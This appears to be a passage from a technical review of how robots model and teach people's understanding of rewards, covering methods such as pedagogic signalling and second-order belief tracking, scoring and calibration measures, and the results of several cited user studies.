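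In a pilot study, 12 people each worked with one virtual robot that expected teaching and another that didn't. The teaching-aware robot did significantly better with five possible recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The participants mostly had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which robot expected to be taught, so the result is weak evidence of whether people teach without being prompted. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots.

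### Agreeing on a signal in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games where one exchange is enough to settle what the person wants. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

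A person working alone on shape A would have to start with a block at the side, while one working on shape B could start with the side or the top. If the robot's starting probability for A is b, a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.2, that is one third, so the robot still treats B as more likely and puts its block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot assigns B a probability of 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible because a person who wants shape A has no action that can correct it in time to get that shape.

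Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, works through a short chain of imagined players:

1. Imagine a person who acts as if she were alone.
2. Imagine a robot that expects this person and usually, but not always, chooses the response it thinks best.
3. Imagine a person who chooses whatever works best with that robot.
4. Have the real robot interpret the real person as if she were the person in step 3.

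With b = 0.2 and the imagined robot's β set to 1, the person in step 3 would expect these rewards:

| Her move | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She therefore puts a block at the side to signal A and at the top to signal B. The real robot can now treat a block at the side as a clear request for A, even though it initially thought B four times as likely. This works only because the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose the response it thought best, someone who wanted A would expect zero reward from either move and have no reason to prefer the side.

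The method solves the whole game optimally if every possible goal has its own distinct signals and none of them reduces the reward. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The paperclip game meets neither condition because it has only three moves for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the informative move reduces the person's reward by 0.02.

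The block game also gives a concrete case of Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose people want A in 20% of games, and those who aren't teaching choose evenly between equally good moves. The share of games that end with the right shape is then:

| | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects no teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 100% | 80% |
| Person doesn't teach | 60% | 80% |

On these figures, a robot that doesn't expect teaching is the safer choice for strangers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of criticism by arguing that a robot that expects teaching gives the person more control over the outcome. In the block game, a person who knows the signals can always get the shape she wants from it, whereas the robot that doesn't expect teaching never builds A. That seems a good argument for someone who will use the same robot every day. However, they tested the method only by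 calculation, and the theory assumes the person reliably picks the better signal.

### What the partner thinks I know

In all these games, the person can work out exactly what the robot believes, because both start with the same probabilities and see the same events. A real teacher has to guess, and she may stop teaching too early because she thinks the robot has understood. To detect this, the robot needs a model of what she thinks it knows.

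The interactive POMDP, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, can include such a model. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes each of its states as a pair made up of a state of the world and a model of the other participant. That model is itself an interactive POMDP, one level lower. At level 2, an agent can represent what its partner thinks the agent knows, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind.

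Suppose an agent in the corridor assigns a probability of 0.5 to there being a reward of 100 on the right (r2). The agent is about to set off alone. Its partner knows whether the reward is there and could mention it, but says nothing. What the agent should conclude from this silence depends on what the partner thinks the agent knows about r2.

| Hidden state | Starting belief | Probability of silence | Belief after silence |
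|---|---|---|---|
| no reward on the right | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| reward, and the partner thinks I know about it | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| reward, and the partner thinks I don't know | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The probability of the reward falls to one third. An agent that left out the middle row and split its starting belief equally between the other two would lower this probability to 0.09 and probably ignore the right-hand end. The agent could avoid much of this uncertainty by saying beforehand that it doesn't know what is on the right. Saying so changes only the partner's view of the agent, but it makes her next silence far more informative.

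Here the partner's view can take only two values. In a full interactive POMDP, it is a probability, and the update has an extra factor for how that probability changes after each of the partner's observations. Even a coarse version grows quickly. If the agent records "no", "unsure" or "yes" for whether the partner thinks the agent knows about each reward component, every added component triples the number of possible combinations.

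| What the agent tracks for each component | Values per component | States in the five-cell corridor | Hidden combinations with 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the partner knows about it | 2 | 20 | 1,024 |
| also whether the partner thinks the agent knows | 6 | 180 | about 60 million |
| also whether the partner thinks the agent thinks the partner knows | 18 | 1,620 | about 3.6 trillion |

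Callaghan and colleagues use the framework to track beliefs. They don't solve it to plan the agent's actions, which would be the most computationally demanding part, and instead use a simpler rule to choose what the agent should say.

### Correcting a teacher's view of the learner

In the experiment, a person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. A rule might put red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and allow green cards in either. There are 24 such rules. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner replies with a statement about what it knows. The teacher ends the session when she thinks the learner has learned the rule.

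Callaghan and colleagues expected two habits to mislead teachers. Someone teaching the red and blue rule may keep placing red and blue cards, without using cards that would rule out shape or number. She may also interpret the learner's statements as being about colour because she expects them to be. The learner has several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly these habits affect her, and checks which one best predicts her choice of cards.

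It then compares what it knows with what the teacher probably thinks it knows. If the difference is large enough, it says something like "It seems you want me to know that the rule is about shape, but it could still be about fill." Otherwise it makes an ordinary statement about one thing it knows or is unsure of.

The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding three who hadn't understood the task and two whose software had failed. Each participant taught three learners, in varying order. One learner had the second-order model. The other two didn't, but they sometimes made two ordinary statements together so that they wouldn't give less information than the first. One of them did this when the second-order model would have intervened, and the other did it at random times.

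The main measure was how much information each card gave the learner, relative to the best card available. After the learner had made two statements, teachers chose significantly more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either of the other learners (p < 0.003 for both comparisons). For a fair comparison, the researchers left out the random learner's first two rounds, when almost any card is informative.

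Participants also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average against 3.14 for each of the others. The evidence for faster teaching was weaker. Teachers placed fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the one that had the same timing (p < 0.044), but the overall test across all three learners was only marginal (p < 0.082). The learners did not differ significantly in total time, the number of unnecessary cards, or how confident teachers felt about what the learner had understood, and many participants couldn't tell the learners apart.

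The learner in this study was learning a sorting rule, not a reward. The method could represent a reward by treating each possible reward function as a rule, but the experiment doesn't show that people would respond similarly when teaching a reward function.

### Asking about a neglected part of the reward

A robot can also tell the teacher directly which part of the reward it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The robot should keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from people and a laptop. While concentrating on the cup, the person may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot then can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

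In the model, each feature i has a reward weight θᵢ and an attention level βᵢ, and the probability of a demonstrated route is proportional to exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ), where φᵢ is the total amount of feature i along the route. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ explains the route about equally well.

To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that the person is controlling should stay fairly constant. The robot compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either did or didn't care about the feature. It then tells the person which feature they probably neglected, for example by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives a high β to the feature it asked about and a low β to the others.

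In simulation, asking about the features the method picked generally recovered the reward better than asking about random ones. Merker and colleagues then tested the question itself with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told everyone about all four goals, and the robot always named the correct feature, so this part of the study didn't test whether it could find the gap.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot … | Average change in reward, as a share of the possible range |
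|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| showed what it would currently do | −0.016 |
| named the feature | +0.021 |

The improvement is small but statistically significant, and it came largely from how the robot learned from the demonstrations. When all demonstrations and features had equal weight, the result for naming the feature fell to −0.017. When all three conditions used the special weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming a feature seems to help mainly because it gives the robot information about what the person is paying attention to. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred seeing the robot's plan, and two preferred no guidance.

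### When each side knows only part of the reward

None of these robots considers that the person might be wrong about the reward. They differ in what they model besides their own uncertainty:

| System | What the robot is unsure of | What it models about the person |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the faster method of Malik and colleagues | the reward parameter θ | how she acts, given θ and what the robot will do next |
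| Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot | the reward | that she is trying to inform a literal robot |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method | her goal | that she expects the robot to interpret her literally |
| Callaghan and colleagues' learner | the sorting rule | what she thinks the learner knows |
| Merker and colleagues' robot | the reward weights | which features she paid attention to |

In these systems, only the person needs a model of the other's reward understanding, because only the robot's understanding is assumed to be incomplete. If a demonstrator did not know that the laptop mattered, Merker and colleagues' robot would notice that the distance from the laptop varied across her demonstrations and ask about it. But it would treat her next demonstrations as reliable evidence of the true reward, even if she was guessing.

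Now suppose the agent in the corridor knows only about the reward of 10 on the left, and initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to its partner knowing about a larger reward on the right. The partner then steps right.

| Explanation | Starting belief | Probability of a right step | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing on the right, and the partner doesn't know about the 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
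| nothing on the right, and the partner knows about the 10 but slipped | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| the partner knows about a larger reward on the right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

An agent that was sure it knew the whole reward would leave out the last row. After one step, it would be 83% confident that its partner was the one missing something, and it might talk her out of collecting the 100. Including the last row makes the problem harder to solve, because Malik and colleagues' shortcut needs one player who knows everything, and here there may not be one.

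The agent could say that it believes there is 10 on the left and that it knows of nothing on the right. A partner who didn't know about the 10 would learn of it, and one who knows about the 100 could see what the agent is missing. This resembles what Yuan and colleagues, in a 2022 paper in *Science Robotics*, called "bidirectional human-robot value alignment", in which a robot learns what a person values while also showing her what it currently understands. In the corridor, however, neither partner's view can serve as the standard for correcting the other's, so they have to combine what they know.

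The partners may also need to learn what each other intends and can do, and how far to trust each other. Suppose a person carries a tray past a robot that is waiting to take it. She may want it somewhere the robot doesn't know about, or she may doubt that the robot can carry it. Her walking past is evidence for both explanations, and asking where the tray should go would address only the first. If the robot first carries an empty tray while she watches, she can judge its ability. If she still carries the next tray herself, the robot has more reason to ask where she is taking it.

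## Testing whether the estimate matches what people know

An experiment on reward understanding can test whether the agent's estimate of the partner's knowledge is right, whether the partner has learned the reward, or whether the partner acts well. The results can differ even in the corridor. If the agent says "go right" without mentioning the reward of 100, a partner who obeys acts well without having learned the reward. The agent's estimate is then wrong if it takes the move as a sign of knowledge. A partner who thinks the right side is blocked can learn about the 100 and still go left. An agent can also be right that its partner doesn't know about the 100 but never mention it.

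### Scoring the agent's belief

The simplest score is how often the agent assigns the highest probability to the partner's true knowledge state, but this ignores the agent's confidence. After two left steps, the full Bayesian update and RARE's printed observation rule both rank (1,0) as most probable, so they would get the same score, even though the full update gives it a probability of 0.75 and RARE's rule gives it only 0.405.

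The log score does distinguish them. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true state. A perfect score is 0, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches 0.

| Partner's true state, after two left steps | Full update | RARE's printed rule | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | −0.29 | −0.90 | −1.39 |
| (0,0) | −1.46 | −1.46 | −1.39 |
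| (0,1) or (1,1) | −4.68 | −1.70 | −1.39 |
| **Average, if partners slip 10% of the time** | **−0.64** | **−1.05** | **−1.39** |
| **Average, if partners slip 30% of the time** | **−1.47** | **−1.21** | **−1.39** |

The averages assume that the four kinds of partner are equally common to begin with. The full update performs best by a wide margin when partners slip as often as the agent assumes. If they slip three times as often, it does worse than ignoring the moves, because it assigns too much probability to its wrong conclusions.

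A calibration test checks for this kind of overconfidence. When a well-calibrated agent gives a probability of 75%, it is right about 75% of the time. Suppose that, as in an earlier example, one partner in five knows about both rewards but thinks the right side is blocked, and the agent has left this possibility off its list. It will be 98% sure that partners who step left twice don't know about the 100, but it will be right about only 56% of them. A calibration test would show that the agent is overconfident, but not which possibility it left out.

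An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, for example if it always gives each of four equally common states a probability of 25%. Calibration tests also need many partners. With 30 partners, a hit rate of 75% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish from 60% or 90%.

Neither measure reflects whether an error matters. After two right steps, the agent can't distinguish (0,1) from (1,1), and its log score is −0.84 whichever is true, but the confusion does no harm while the 100 is there. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), an experiment with 101 people, accounts for the effect of errors by measuring a robot's regret. It draws possible rewards from the robot's belief about the reward, finds the best behaviour under each, and averages the true reward lost. A coaching agent could similarly draw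 knowledge states from its belief about what its partner knows, work out what it would say to each, and average the loss given what the partner really knows.

### Finding out the right answer

All these scores require the partner's true knowledge state, which the researcher sets when the partner is simulated. Kolb and colleagues compared the robot's map of the person's beliefs with the simulated person's actual beliefs in a simulated household. They matched objects of the same kind to minimize the total distance, so mixing up two identical spoons didn't count as an error, and then divided that distance by the number of objects.

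They also measured how far the person's beliefs were from the truth. This matters because if the person already knows where everything is, a robot that assumes so gets a perfect score. The same goes for reward components. If nine in ten Sudoku players know the rule about touching, an agent that always assumes they know it is right 90% of the time but never helps the players who don't.

Kolb and colleagues also ran a walk-through in which nothing had moved, so the error should have stayed near zero. It was just under 0.25 metres, which they attribute to the simulator. Much of the 0.36-metre error in their main test may therefore come from the simulator rather than the method.

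A more basic weakness of simulated partners is that they learn and act as the researcher's model says they do. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017; journal version 2019), Huang, Held and colleagues had a simulated car teach people its driving style by example. They wrote several models of how a viewer might infer the car's reward, used each model to choose a set of examples, and tested the sets on simulated viewers who learned exactly as one of the models assumed. Each set did best with the viewers it was meant for, which the researchers note was true by design. A simulated viewer who made perfect inferences learned equally well from every set, even a random one. They took this as a sign that real people don't make perfect inferences.

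A researcher can also roughly control what real people know. Some Sudoku players could be told only the row rule, some only the rule about touching, and some both. After each move, the researcher would record the agent's belief before the agent said anything, and compare it with what the player had been told. A quiz would show whether the briefing had worked, but it would have to come after the game so that it didn't give the rules away.

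Quizzes are also an imperfect measure of what people know. If people answer one question in ten carelessly, even a perfect estimate will agree with only about 90% of their answers.

Few studies compare an inferred state with what people report, and the closest ones concern something other than the reward. Rafferty and colleagues' spaceship experiment tested beliefs about what the buttons did, and the model's best guess matched people's stated beliefs in 73% of flight plans. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, asked people about the state of a kitchen.

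Kolb and Feigh had participants play a version of *Overcooked* with a robot, seeing only part of the kitchen at a time. The game paused every 30 seconds for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. The researchers later replayed each game, worked out what the person could have seen, and used handwritten rules to predict the answers. A prediction scored one point if it matched the person's answer, or half a point if it nearly matched on a question about location.

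The analysis included 30 of the 42 people recruited, those who had made at least one soup in every kitchen and got at least one question right. The predictions scored between 55% and 75% on average. Limiting what the robot could see didn't significantly lower the score. The language model GPT-4, given the same record of what the person had seen, did about as well as the handwritten rules.

The scores were also almost identical to people's scores when Kolb and Feigh marked their answers against the truth, so an agent that assumed everyone knew everything would have predicted the answers about as well as the model did. Kolb and Feigh explain that players soon saw most of the changes that mattered, though they didn't always remember them. The model tracked what players had seen, but most of the players' errors seem to have come from what they did with that information afterwards.

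*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) makes a similar comparison for trust. After each trial, people rated their trust in a robot from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with a hidden trust state inferred by their model. They first averaged the ratings and the model's estimates over three trials, which smooths out some of the individual errors. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating. This shows that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that it is calibrated.

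### Choosing correctly without knowing why

In the second of two studies of SPEAR, Tabrez and colleagues directly compared what people knew with how they acted. They gave 38 people five short online tasks: two about routes across a grid, two about rescues from a burning building, and one about a robot clearing a table. Each task hid some of the relevant facts. People chose an action, received an explanation, and chose again.

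Half of the participants got reward explanations like SPEAR's, such as a warning about bad rewards in the purple and orange cells. The other half got a step-by-step plan, beginning with something like "move one cell to your right". GPT-4 wrote the plans from descriptions people gave in the first study, and experts checked them.

| | Reward explanation | Step-by-step plan | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with accurate knowledge afterwards, out of 5 | 4.11 | 1.82 | < 0.0001 |
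| Tasks with the correct choice afterwards, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.74 | 0.157 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.009 |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.56 | 2.73 | 0.076 |

(Nineteen whole-number scores can't average 1.82, so either some answers earned half marks or there is a small slip in the figure. The gap is far too large for this to matter.)

The people with plans unsurprisingly knew less about the rewards, since nobody had told them what the rewards were. More usefully, they hardly needed this knowledge to choose correctly. They did so in 95% of the tasks, but had accurate knowledge of the rewards in only 36%. One of them wrote, "I followed the directions from the agent closely and ignored what I first selected."

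Tabrez and colleagues had predicted that the two groups would choose about equally well, and they take the lack of a significant difference as support. With only 19 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for one group, and the plan group's average was higher. Still, nobody could have guessed from the correct choices which group knew more.

So correct action after instruction is weak evidence of reward understanding, and an agent that gives instructions has to allow for this in its observation model. Suppose the partner in the corridor has taken one step left, and the agent gives a probability of 0.125 to their knowing about the 100. The agent says "turn round and keep going right", and the partner takes three steps right to the end. If the agent scores these steps as if the partner had chosen them freely, the probability rises to 0.70. If anyone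 would follow the instruction nine times in ten, whatever they knew, it should stay at 0.125. The difference will show in the next game, when the agent says nothing and the partner may well turn left again. (Collecting the 100 might teach the partner about it, of course, but that would be learning from the outcome.)

The experiment shows that people can understand and use this kind of message. It didn't test whether SPEAR can find what someone doesn't know, because the explanation depended on the person's group, not on an estimate of their knowledge.

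The first study measured which kind of message people prefer. Twelve graduate researchers in AI and robotics ranked three ways of describing the same rewards: coordinates, exact phrases, and the broader phrases that SPEAR uses to keep messages short. Nine of the 12 said they would choose the broader phrases for further tasks. They tended to rank coordinates above exact phrases on the two simple grid tasks, and mostly did the reverse on the harder tasks. They had already seen the best behaviour when they ranked the messages, so the study recorded their opinions about what would help and didn't measure what they would have learned.

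### Predicting what a robot will do

Another way to test reward understanding is to ask people what the robot would do in a situation they haven't seen, where a memorised plan is little use. Huang and colleagues chose this approach because they couldn't ask people to write down reward weights, and because people find it hard to drive like someone else. In each of six new traffic situations, participants watched four possible routes for the robot car, picked the one that best matched its style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

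The experiment included 191 people, and the analysis kept the 161 who could say afterwards what the car's two possible goals had been. It tested each model of the learner indirectly, by measuring how well people did after seeing the examples that model had selected. The model that assumed perfect inference selected a single example, since one was enough to rule out every other reward. The best model assumed that people can't tell apart rewards that lead to similar-looking routes, and its examples worked significantly better than the single example (p = 0.025). But most of the imperfect-learner models did little better than the perfect-inference model, and even the best didn't significantly beat a set of random situations (p = 0.23).

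People had trouble for a reason that none of the models accounted for. If they saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it would always merge in front. They then did worse on merging situations than people who had seen no merging at all. Adding examples of every manoeuvre to the best model's choices made them beat the random set, though only just (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), so a model can evidently improve teaching even when it is wrong about how people learn.

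Lee and colleagues used a similar test for their closed-loop teaching system, with more people and two tasks. One was the delivery task. In the other, which was harder, a robot could pick up a skateboard to make its moves cheaper. Participants first learned from demonstrations, then predicted the robot's route on six new maps for each task. The three groups differed in what happened during the lessons:

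- in the open condition, people saw only demonstrations;
- in the partial condition, they also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they were wrong;
- in the full condition, a wrong answer also led to remedial demonstrations and tests.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and removed two from the full condition, one who made no mistakes during the lessons and one who needed an unusually large number of tests. That left 68 people in each of the three groups. The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests.

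Mean regret was 0.42 in the open condition, 0.29 in the partial one and 0.24 in the full one. Only the difference between open and full was significant (p = 0.027). It came mostly from the skateboard task, where full feedback cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. The averages imply that regret for deliveries fell only from about 0.22 to 0.15.

People's ratings of their own understanding didn't reflect this improvement. In the skateboard task, people rated the partial condition lower for usability than the demonstrations alone (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Some people in the partial condition asked for more demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues suspect that people find it frustrating to learn they are wrong without getting further help.

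These results support the teaching method as a whole. They don't show that the particle filter accurately estimated what people knew, because the full condition also differed from the open one in its tests, corrections, and extra demonstrations. To isolate the effect of adapting to each person's answers with the filter, the researchers would need another group with the same tests and remedial lessons, but with examples that didn't depend on anyone's answers.

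An easier check is to give the filter a log score on each test, based on the probability it implied beforehand for the route the person went on to predict. Lee and colleagues made their data and code available, so others could try this. A good score would still be indirect evidence about the weights people believe, because different weights can lead to the same choices. In the delivery task, someone who thinks mud is as bad as 2.5 steps will take every two-step detour and refuse every four-step one, just like someone who knows that the true figure is 3.

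Because participants heard in advance which features the reward contained, the study also leaves open whether the filter would notice that someone had never heard of a reward. (They still had to work out which features were good or bad, and by how much, from coloured shapes that stood for mud and the other objects.)

### Asking people for their reasons

Narayan's study of erroneous examples, a 2025 thesis that appeared online in August 2026, used the same lessons in the partial condition and changed only the tests. A control group of 14 people predicted the robot's route. A second group of 13 did the same and explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 first saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave and explained the right one. The wrong routes were common mistakes that learners had made in Lee and colleagues' data.

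In mathematics lessons, this kind of exercise has helped pupils remember what they learned. This study did not support any of its six hypotheses about the exercise's benefits. The groups didn't differ significantly in correct predictions or regret, either straight after the lessons or a day later, and they gave similar ratings for mental effort and how much they had learned. Only eight of the 13 people in the second group came back for the later test, and Narayan estimated that the study needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

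Every participant followed a fixed set of lessons that the researchers had prepared with the particle filter, so the study couldn't test whether the filter can track an individual learner. The participants' written explanations are still relevant to one of the filter's assumptions, that people infer a reward from the robot's behaviour and then work out what that reward implies. Two coders sorted 363 explanations by type of reasoning. They agreed on 78% of a shared sample, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

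Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly wrote about the costs and benefits of different features, as the filter assumes. One wrote that reaching a green shape, which stood for a recharging station, added too much distance to be worthwhile. These 15 also tended to predict the robot's routes better than the others. Four people mostly restated the task, three mostly said how confident or confused they felt, two mostly copied earlier examples, and one fitted none of these groups. (Some answers were brief or made no sense, so a few people may have reasoned about rewards without saying so.)

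One participant wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously." If someone who does this answers correctly, the filter will narrow its estimate of reward weights that the person may never have thought about. Narayan used the explanations to classify how people reason. A researcher could also compare each explanation with the filter's estimate at the time, for instance by checking whether the filter gave recharging a low weight for the person who thought the green shape wasn't worth the trip.

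## Testing whether the team performs better

An agent can be right about what its partner doesn't know and still not help, because the partner may ignore what it says. Researchers therefore also have to measure how well the team performs to find out whether modelling the partner is worthwhile. The 2019 RARE study measured this with the coloured-block Sudoku game, although its hypotheses were all about what people thought of the robot.

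### Warnings with and without a reason

Tabrez and colleagues recruited 26 people from a university, all with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. After learning the rules, each person solved one-move test puzzles to show that they understood them. Each person then filled one side of the board while a robot arm filled the other at the same time. Both worked towards the middle, where their last rows met, so an early choice could leave a cell with no legal colour much later.

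The robot knew every solution and modelled the player with three comprehension features. It interrupted whenever a player picked a block that would make the game impossible to finish. It told one group only that the move would lead to failure, and told the other group which rule it would break as well. If the player placed the block anyway, the robot ended the game. Each group had ten people, and the remaining six participants never picked such a block, so they heard no warnings.

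Eight of the ten games with bare warnings ended in failure, compared with two of the ten where warnings came with reasons. The paper doesn't test this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p of about 0.02. The failure rates are still very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 44% to 97% without reasons and 3% to 56% with them.

Tabrez and colleagues had expected that bare warnings might make games take longer, but they hadn't predicted that people would ignore them. Since they noticed the difference afterwards, it needs repeating in a study designed to test it.

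After the game, people rated the robot on several seven-point scales:

| Rating | Reasons compared with bare warnings | Reasons compared with no interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | higher, p < 0.009 | higher, p = 0.013 |
| Intelligence | no significant difference, p = 0.225 | higher, p = 0.003 |
| Sociability | no significant effect across the three groups, p = 0.1 | |

Tabrez (2024) later summarised the results in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, writing that people saw robots that gave reasons as more helpful, useful and intelligent. The finding about intelligence holds only in comparison with the uninterrupted group, whose members were not randomly assigned. They were the players who made no serious mistakes, so they may have been better at the game, and they never heard the robot offer help.

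Leaving those six people out doesn't bias the comparison between the two kinds of warning, because everyone had the same experience until the first warning. The helpfulness ratings are harder to interpret because most people in the bare-warning group had just lost the game, which may have affected their opinion of the robot.

#### What the reasons added

Both groups had the same error detection, so the study tested the effect of giving reasons, not of inferring what players knew. A robot with no model of the player could probably have given the same warnings and reasons, because it could work out from the board which rule a bad move would eventually break.

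The reasons may have helped mainly by making the warnings believable. Several people in the bare-warning group wrote that they hadn't trusted the robot, and one complained that it "did not give details regarding the wrong step". *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a similar problem with a robot that told people it knew the best way to do a task. People couldn't check this claim, and they may have found it unhelpful without more information.

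Some players may also have learned something about the rules. One wrote that the robot's input "made me question my understanding of the game". But many of the mistakes probably came from poor planning, which the one-move puzzles couldn't test.

The two people who lost despite being given reasons show that people don't always notice or believe a rule they are told. One was so absorbed in the game that they noticed only "some sound from the robot". The other had started to see the robot as a competitor and doubted its advice. RARE's model would still have marked both players as knowing the rule.

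### When the robot can block a move

Reasons may matter less when the robot can physically stop a mistake. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue et al., 2024), people steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. The person and the robot both knew the reward, but each had some wrong information about which squares were slippery.

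If the person chose a move that looked dangerous or wasteful, the robot could block it or make a different move, with or without an explanation. If the person kept choosing the same move, the robot let them make it. The analysis covered 29 people, who each played two rounds with each kind of intervention and two with no help. All the interventions significantly improved the team's score, but adding an explanation made no significant difference.

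Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for explanations to help. Explanations may also have failed to help because the robot could prevent a mistake without persuading anyone. In the Sudoku game, by contrast, a player who didn't believe the warning could place the block anyway.

The team scored highest when the robot took control, but most people liked working with the robot least when it did this without explaining. People most often preferred the robot that blocked a move and explained why. People might therefore stop using an agent chosen only for its effect on the score.

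In a second study, with 25 people in the analysis, the robot estimated how likely each person was to accept its interventions and used that estimate to plan ahead. Teams scored significantly higher with this robot than with one that followed a fixed rule, and 68% of participants ranked it first. This is evidence that adapting to a partner can help, but the study didn't test modelling a partner's reward understanding, because the robot was estimating compliance.

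The two robots also planned differently, so the estimate may not explain the whole improvement. A version of the planner with no model of the person did worse than the full system, but Natarajan and colleagues tested it only with simulated people.

### Learning from a robot's failures

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* also suggests that it may sometimes be better to let people learn by watching a robot fail. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a robot that deliberately let people see it fail in their table-clearing task, where the robot can't lift the farther bottle until the person empties it.

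They recruited 60 people, who each played three rounds, and varied two things between groups:

- **What the robot assumed about learning.** One robot assumed that people learn only about the action they have just seen. The other assumed that seeing one action could teach them the results of every action.
- **How the robot found out what people had learned.** In some groups, the experimenter asked what the person would do if the robot repeated its action, and entered the answer into the program. In the others, the robot had to infer this from the person's next move.

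Teams whose robot made the narrower assumption cleared 42% more objects when the robot inferred what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them. The robot's assumption had a significant main effect (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001), but whether the experimenter asked did not.

The other robot began by fetching only the closer bottle. When it tried to fetch both in the second round, six of the ten people in the group without questions hadn't emptied the farther bottle, so it failed. Two of the four who had emptied it said they did so because there was time. With the better robot, which tried for both bottles from the start, everyone had learned to empty the farther one by the third round. (Four equal groups would have had 15 people each, so either the groups were uneven or the count of ten leaves some people out.)

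This is more direct evidence than the RARE study that a better model of a partner's knowledge can increase the team's reward. The two robots had the same abilities and differed only in how they expected people to learn about the payoffs.

However, the experiment didn't include a robot with no model of learning. In the groups without questions, the better robot tried for both bottles in every round, whatever the person did, so a robot with that plan written in advance would have behaved the same way. The benefit therefore came from choosing a good plan for people in general, not from tracking what each person knew.

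Asking people questions could have changed the robot's plan. If someone still hadn't learned to empty the bottle after the first failure, the robot's best choice would have been to stay idle for the last two rounds. But asking wouldn't have increased the reward much. At the assumed learning rate of 0.9, it raises the expected total over three rounds from 7.56 objects to 7.60. At the observed rate of 0.73, it raises the total from about 6.6 to 6.9. The lack of a significant effect is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that knowing what a partner has learned is generally worthless.

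Nikolaidis and colleagues also compared the two assumptions in simulation. For each game length, they generated 1,000 random payoff tables and ran the robots 100 times on each. The robots did equally well in one-round games, where nobody had time to use what they learned. In longer games, the better robot was ahead over a wide range of lengths, but its advantage eventually shrank as the simulated people learned the payoffs anyway.

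These simulated people learned exactly as the robot that performed better assumed. The simulations show that a wrong model of learning can reduce the reward in many tasks, but they can't show which model describes real people accurately.

### Explaining advice at the right time

To rate the timing rule of Luebbers and colleagues, ten graduate students watched recordings of 21-turn treasure hunts. Whenever a recording paused, they scored how useful a justification would be at that moment.

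| When the drones gave a justification | Number of justifications | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
| when the person's expectations probably differed from the advice | 5 | 4.16 |

The last two methods gave the same number of justifications, so the higher rating can't be due to interrupting less often. But the raters were robotics and human–computer interaction students who weren't playing the game. Their ratings don't show whether better timing would help a player find more treasure.

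In a larger online experiment, people played the game, but everyone who received justifications got them under the same timing rule. Luebbers and colleagues recruited 104 people and analysed the games of 91. Each person had two rounds of 60 turns to search a maze with 25 treasures. Some people saw justifications that compared the results they could expect from the old and new paths. Others saw how likely they were to find treasure in different places, and the rest saw no justification.

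| | Compared the results of the paths | Showed where treasure was likely | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
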